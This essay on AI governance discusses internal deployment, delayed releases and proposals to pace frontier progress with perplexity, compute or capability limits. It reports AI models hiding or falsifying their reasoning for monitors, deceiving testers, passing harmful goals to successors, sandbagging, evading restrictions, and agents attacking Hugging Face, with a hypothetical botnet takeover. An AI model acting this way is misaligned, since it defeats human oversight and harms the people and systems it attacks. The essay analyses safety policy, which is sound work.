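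Keeping a model internal has advantages. Criminals can't query it to search for jailbreaks, and the company can monitor a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers. It could still sell some of the model's benefits, for instance through science or business products that use the model without giving customers direct access.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of the model. The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic support this, since they arose while the companies were training, testing or using their own models, and tighter limits on public access would not have prevented them. Mills's sources also said that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. If so, connecting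 such a model to the company's own code is risky for the same reason that releasing it is unsafe.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back a release can make things worse. Suppose a company uses a model with harmful goals to automate its AI research. The model helps build a more capable successor and may pass those goals on. By the time anyone checks the successor for public release, it may be able to deceive the testers or influence the release decision. The essay therefore recommends that companies intervene before internal use, and advises against delaying a release unless they also slow development and internal deployment.

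Delay also leaves outsiders with an outdated picture of what AI can do. As an illustration, suppose that the length of task a company's best model can complete doubles every four months. If the public always sees models d months late, the internal model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(d/4)

A two-month delay before release puts the internal model ahead of the released one by a factor of 1.4, and an eight-month delay by a factor of 4. Lawmakers, independent researchers and businesses would prepare for the weaker, released model while a small group inside the company controlled the stronger one. Few people outside would know enough to object.

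The essay acknowledges serious arguments for delaying public release. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Release also lets competitors use a model for their own research or train on its answers, which speeds up the whole field. The author considers this plausibly the largest drawback of release, but tentatively thinks that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it. That is hard to accept given the harm the model could do to unpatched software, and Anthropic needed the extra weeks to build safeguards for its next model. The essay's argument is stronger against long delays during which staff keep using a model freely to develop its successor.

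Outsiders can't learn everything they need to know about a model's internal use just because it has been released. Customers had access to GPT-5.6 Sol from 9 July, but they couldn't have learned from their own conversations that hundreds of agents were cooperating in OpenAI's research systems. For that, they needed someone with access to the company's records. After the July breach, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents, in which outside experts could run the models involved and examine their training data.

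OpenAI agreed to some access of this kind in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will work with its internal models and systems. Apollo will study whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so an outside group will be able to examine a model before OpenAI decides whether its own staff may use it.

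## Should developers hold back more capable models until understanding catches up?

By the time outside evaluators examine a model during training, the company has already decided to build it. In the second half of 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic argued that developers should also slow the arrival of more capable models, so that people have time to learn to understand and monitor them.

### The argument and its weak points

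The case for holding back rests on three claims:

1. Nobody can list a more capable model's new abilities in advance.
2. Tests cover only what testers think of.
3. Methods for understanding models improve more slowly than the models' abilities.

If all three are true, each generation of models will contain more that its developers don't know about.

OpenAI's record supports the claim that developers cannot list a model's main new abilities before training, since the company matched its log-perplexity figures with abilities only afterward. Developers could disprove the claim by writing such lists for several models and missing nothing important. But if only a few kinds of ability could cause a catastrophe, developers may need to foresee only those to keep models safe. OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity as a danger when its models improved sharply in that area, so the surprise was when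 the ability arrived and how strong it was.

The claim about tests is too strong, because red-teamers sometimes find problems they weren't looking for. A safer claim is that no open-ended search finds such problems reliably. In AuditBench, even the best tool often missed the hidden behaviour. Even the weaker claim would be doubtful if auditors who didn't know what to look for regularly found nearly everything that researchers had planted.

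Understanding and capability have no common unit, so it is hard to compare how fast they grow. One substitute is the share of planted misbehaviour that monitors catch in successive models. A drop from 80% in one model to 60% in the next would mean understanding was falling behind, while a steady or rising share would mean it was not. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with understanding falling behind. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further as models get better at noticing tests and training. He thinks AI will also speed up work on alignment and monitoring, but probably not enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining.

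Even if all three claims are true, waiting helps only if researchers learn enough in the meantime. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying their alignment risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers current models a "gold mine" for research and believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

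The bacteria comparison could also apply to today's models, though. If studying the models of 2023 revealed so little about those of 2026, studying today's models may reveal little about much stronger ones, and researchers would need to build those to study them. The best reply is that today's models already do some of the things people fear, such as evading restrictions and misleading their monitors. Researchers can work on those problems now, even if others appear only later.

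In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that a mature understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them could easily take decades. He recommended that companies adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them. If he is right, requiring developers to wait until they understand their models would come close to a ban, so anyone who proposes a delay has to specify how much understanding is enough.

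### What the three proposals would slow

In July 2026, employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They wanted the ability to slow the whole field, which is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. Fortune called their wording careful and slightly vague.

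Amodei's essay followed in September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to keep training models but improve their capabilities more slowly. His plan has three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

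The September essay did not specify a pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei added an outline for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants a company to wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and that a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. During that time, it will use new models for safety and security research once it has judged them safe for internal use.

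A waiting period has the most effect when research is fast. Suppose a company needs its newest model to build the next one. If that work takes four months, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to about seven. If AI later cuts the work to one month, the wait lengthens the cycle to four, making progress a quarter as fast as it would be without the wait. No matter how fast the research became, the company could complete at most about four generations a year. With a 14-day wait, the limit would be about 26, which would hardly restrict the company. Both limits apply only if the older model can't do the same research. If it can, the company could keep using it while the new one is held back.

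On 22 November, Pachocki proposed instead that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a "concrete milestone". His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which is becoming less reliable. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

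Pachocki chose perplexity because he believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. Mint quotes him as writing that such a measure would work "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". This matters because limits on researchers' hours or the number of experiments would have little effect if AI took over much of the research. He also wants shared norms for testing models and red-teaming their safety cases before anyone uses the models.

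### What Pachocki left open

PYMNTS points out that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Choosing a first limit is awkward because OpenAI is already past the point where its figures show new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. By thezvi's reading of the company's graph, its next internal model is also some way ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. A limit OpenAI has already crossed would require it to stop using a model it has built, but one just beyond its newest model would let every competitor catch up before anyone had to stop.

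The milestone is equally uncertain. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Developers eager to continue would have reason to treat the existence of a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as enough, whether or not it worked.

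They could agree on a test instead. Researchers might plant 60 cases of misbehaviour in models trained to evade monitoring, and require the new monitor to catch them all. If it did, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5% of such cases. This would leave the same doubt as any blind audit, but outsiders could at least check whether the monitor had passed.

Whoever verifies the limit would need access to the model and to text that wasn't in its training data. Competitors can't use OpenAI's private test code without seeing OpenAI's work, and a company that reported its own score on its own data could choose data that made its model look weaker. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text and run every company's models on it. Embedded evaluators could do this without the weights leaving the company.

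### Can companies compare their scores?

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says that different companies' perplexity scores are not directly comparable. One reason is that changing the tokenizer alters the average loss per token but not the total loss on a file. Companies could easily correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but that would not correct for differences in training data. A model trained mostly on code will do better on a test made of code than an equally capable model trained mostly on books.

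Suleyman's company seems to have made a comparison of this kind. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that in October he told staff that Microsoft's pretrained model was stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol. He based this on internal tests of how well models predict patterns in information, and on technical knowledge of OpenAI's models that Microsoft has as a partner. The claim is unverified, and a rough comparison for a staff meeting is easier to make than one that could stop a competitor's training run, but it suggests that the main obstacle to such comparisons is access to technical information about other developers' models.

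thezvi thinks it would be fine if scores weren't comparable at first, because the most useful information is how each company's models change over time. Each company could then have a limit relative to its own earlier models, although one that started far ahead could keep its lead. He wants every frontier developer to publish its figures, and he criticises Anthropic for preferring tests of capability without naming a specific measure.

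Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. They are right, since a model can be very good at predicting a popular mistake. This is a serious flaw if perplexity is used to decide whether to trust a model's answers, but it matters less if perplexity is used to limit how powerful a model may become, because a model can be wrong about many things and still be good at breaking into computers.

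### Loss, computing power or measured abilities

A limit on loss doesn't account for anything that happens after pretraining, which is its biggest weakness. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, a limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. Pachocki's proposal mentions "other measurements" without naming them.

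A limit on computing power is easier to plan for and check, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before starting it. The limit could also count the computing used in reinforcement learning. But it becomes less effective as methods improve. If Suleyman is right that Microsoft needed only a quarter of the computing OpenAI had used, a limit that would have stopped OpenAI's model could have allowed Microsoft's stronger one.

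In the invented scaling law from earlier, a run of 1,000 units of computing power reached a loss of 1.50. A method four times as efficient gets the effect of 4,000 units from the same 1,000:

2 × 4,000^(−0.1) + 0.5 = 1.37

A company can obey a limit on computing power and still build a better model by using that power more efficiently. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus makes this point in favour of Pachocki's measure, perplexity. Tenobrus isn't sure perplexity is exactly right for pacing, but considers it much better than computing power alone because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, calls perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hopes other companies will publish theirs.

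Anthropic has proposed a narrower use of computing power, as one test of which developers US legislation should cover, without limiting how much they can use. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the plan would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing over time, so it wants yearly reviews and an eventual move to criteria based on capability.

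A limit on measured abilities is the kind of limit most directly tied to the harm people want to prevent, and it counts improvements from any source. However, it has all the problems of testing. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If companies had agreed to stop at 24 hours, nobody could have told from this estimate whether Opus 4.6 was over the limit.

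| Limit on | When developers know the value | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss | during pretraining | better base models, whatever method produced them | gains from later training, longer reasoning and tools |
| computing power | before training | very large runs, including later training if the rule counts it | more efficient methods, and better harnesses |
| measured abilities | once there is a model to test | known dangers, whatever produced them | abilities nobody tests for, weak elicitation and sandbagging |

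Loss would work better as a trigger for testing than as a limit on training. Developers could agree to pause a run when the model reaches a certain loss, test the partly trained model with strong elicitation, and continue only after outsiders had examined the safety case. They would need a second trigger for post-training, perhaps a large jump in any of several measured abilities. These pauses would not reveal every unknown ability, but they would make developers look for new ones before the model got stronger, and developers wouldn't have to guess in advance which loss is dangerous.

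### Can competitors slow down together?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer a joint slowdown to an all-out race, but it does best if it continues while the others slow down, and worst if it slows down alone. Without a way to make and check promises, they all continue.

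Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The value of such a promise depends on how reliable the verification is. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports embedded evaluators but says that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to game them.

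Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators may suspect a cartel when competitors agree to hold back their products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this risk may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly do good. Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and needs government support.

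The US government has shown little interest in slowing down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the idea with the words "whoever wins AI wins". China's response was also hostile, with the state newspaper *Global Times* calling Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. That charge has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China while asking it to cooperate on safety.

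Trump's refusal makes a binding limit unlikely for now, but companies can take some steps without one. Under the voluntary White House accord of September, they agreed to establish safety standards, and Altman believes discussing perplexity could help with this. thezvi thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. That argument works for a delay of months but would be much weaker for a delay of several years, because open-weight models follow the leaders closely.

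Elon Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down but expects research to continue at the same speed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thinks companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. This would be easier to agree on, but it would not address models that cause harm inside the company.

### What would a delay cost?

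Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he presents this as a reason to want AI progress quickly. Existing models would stay in use during a slowdown, so the cost is the extra good that stronger models would have done in that time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's delay costs $600 billion in lost benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

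$600 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.6 percentage points

Nobody can estimate that reduction well, and it could be zero if companies spent the year preparing larger training runs. A short delay to finish a specific task is therefore easier to justify than a long one in the hope that understanding will improve.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but doesn't think companies should regulate themselves. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it down. A limit that applies to every company does tend to protect whoever is ahead. Amodei's motives are a good reason to have someone else set the limit, though they don't affect whether his argument is right. Amodei himself now says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants authorities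 to have the power to block training and internal use as well as release.

Others think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states might get ahead, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. thezvi replies that Amodei never explains the last of these beliefs, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country.

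Anthropic is using its pretraining delay, which lasts until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. The company says it will wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough by January.
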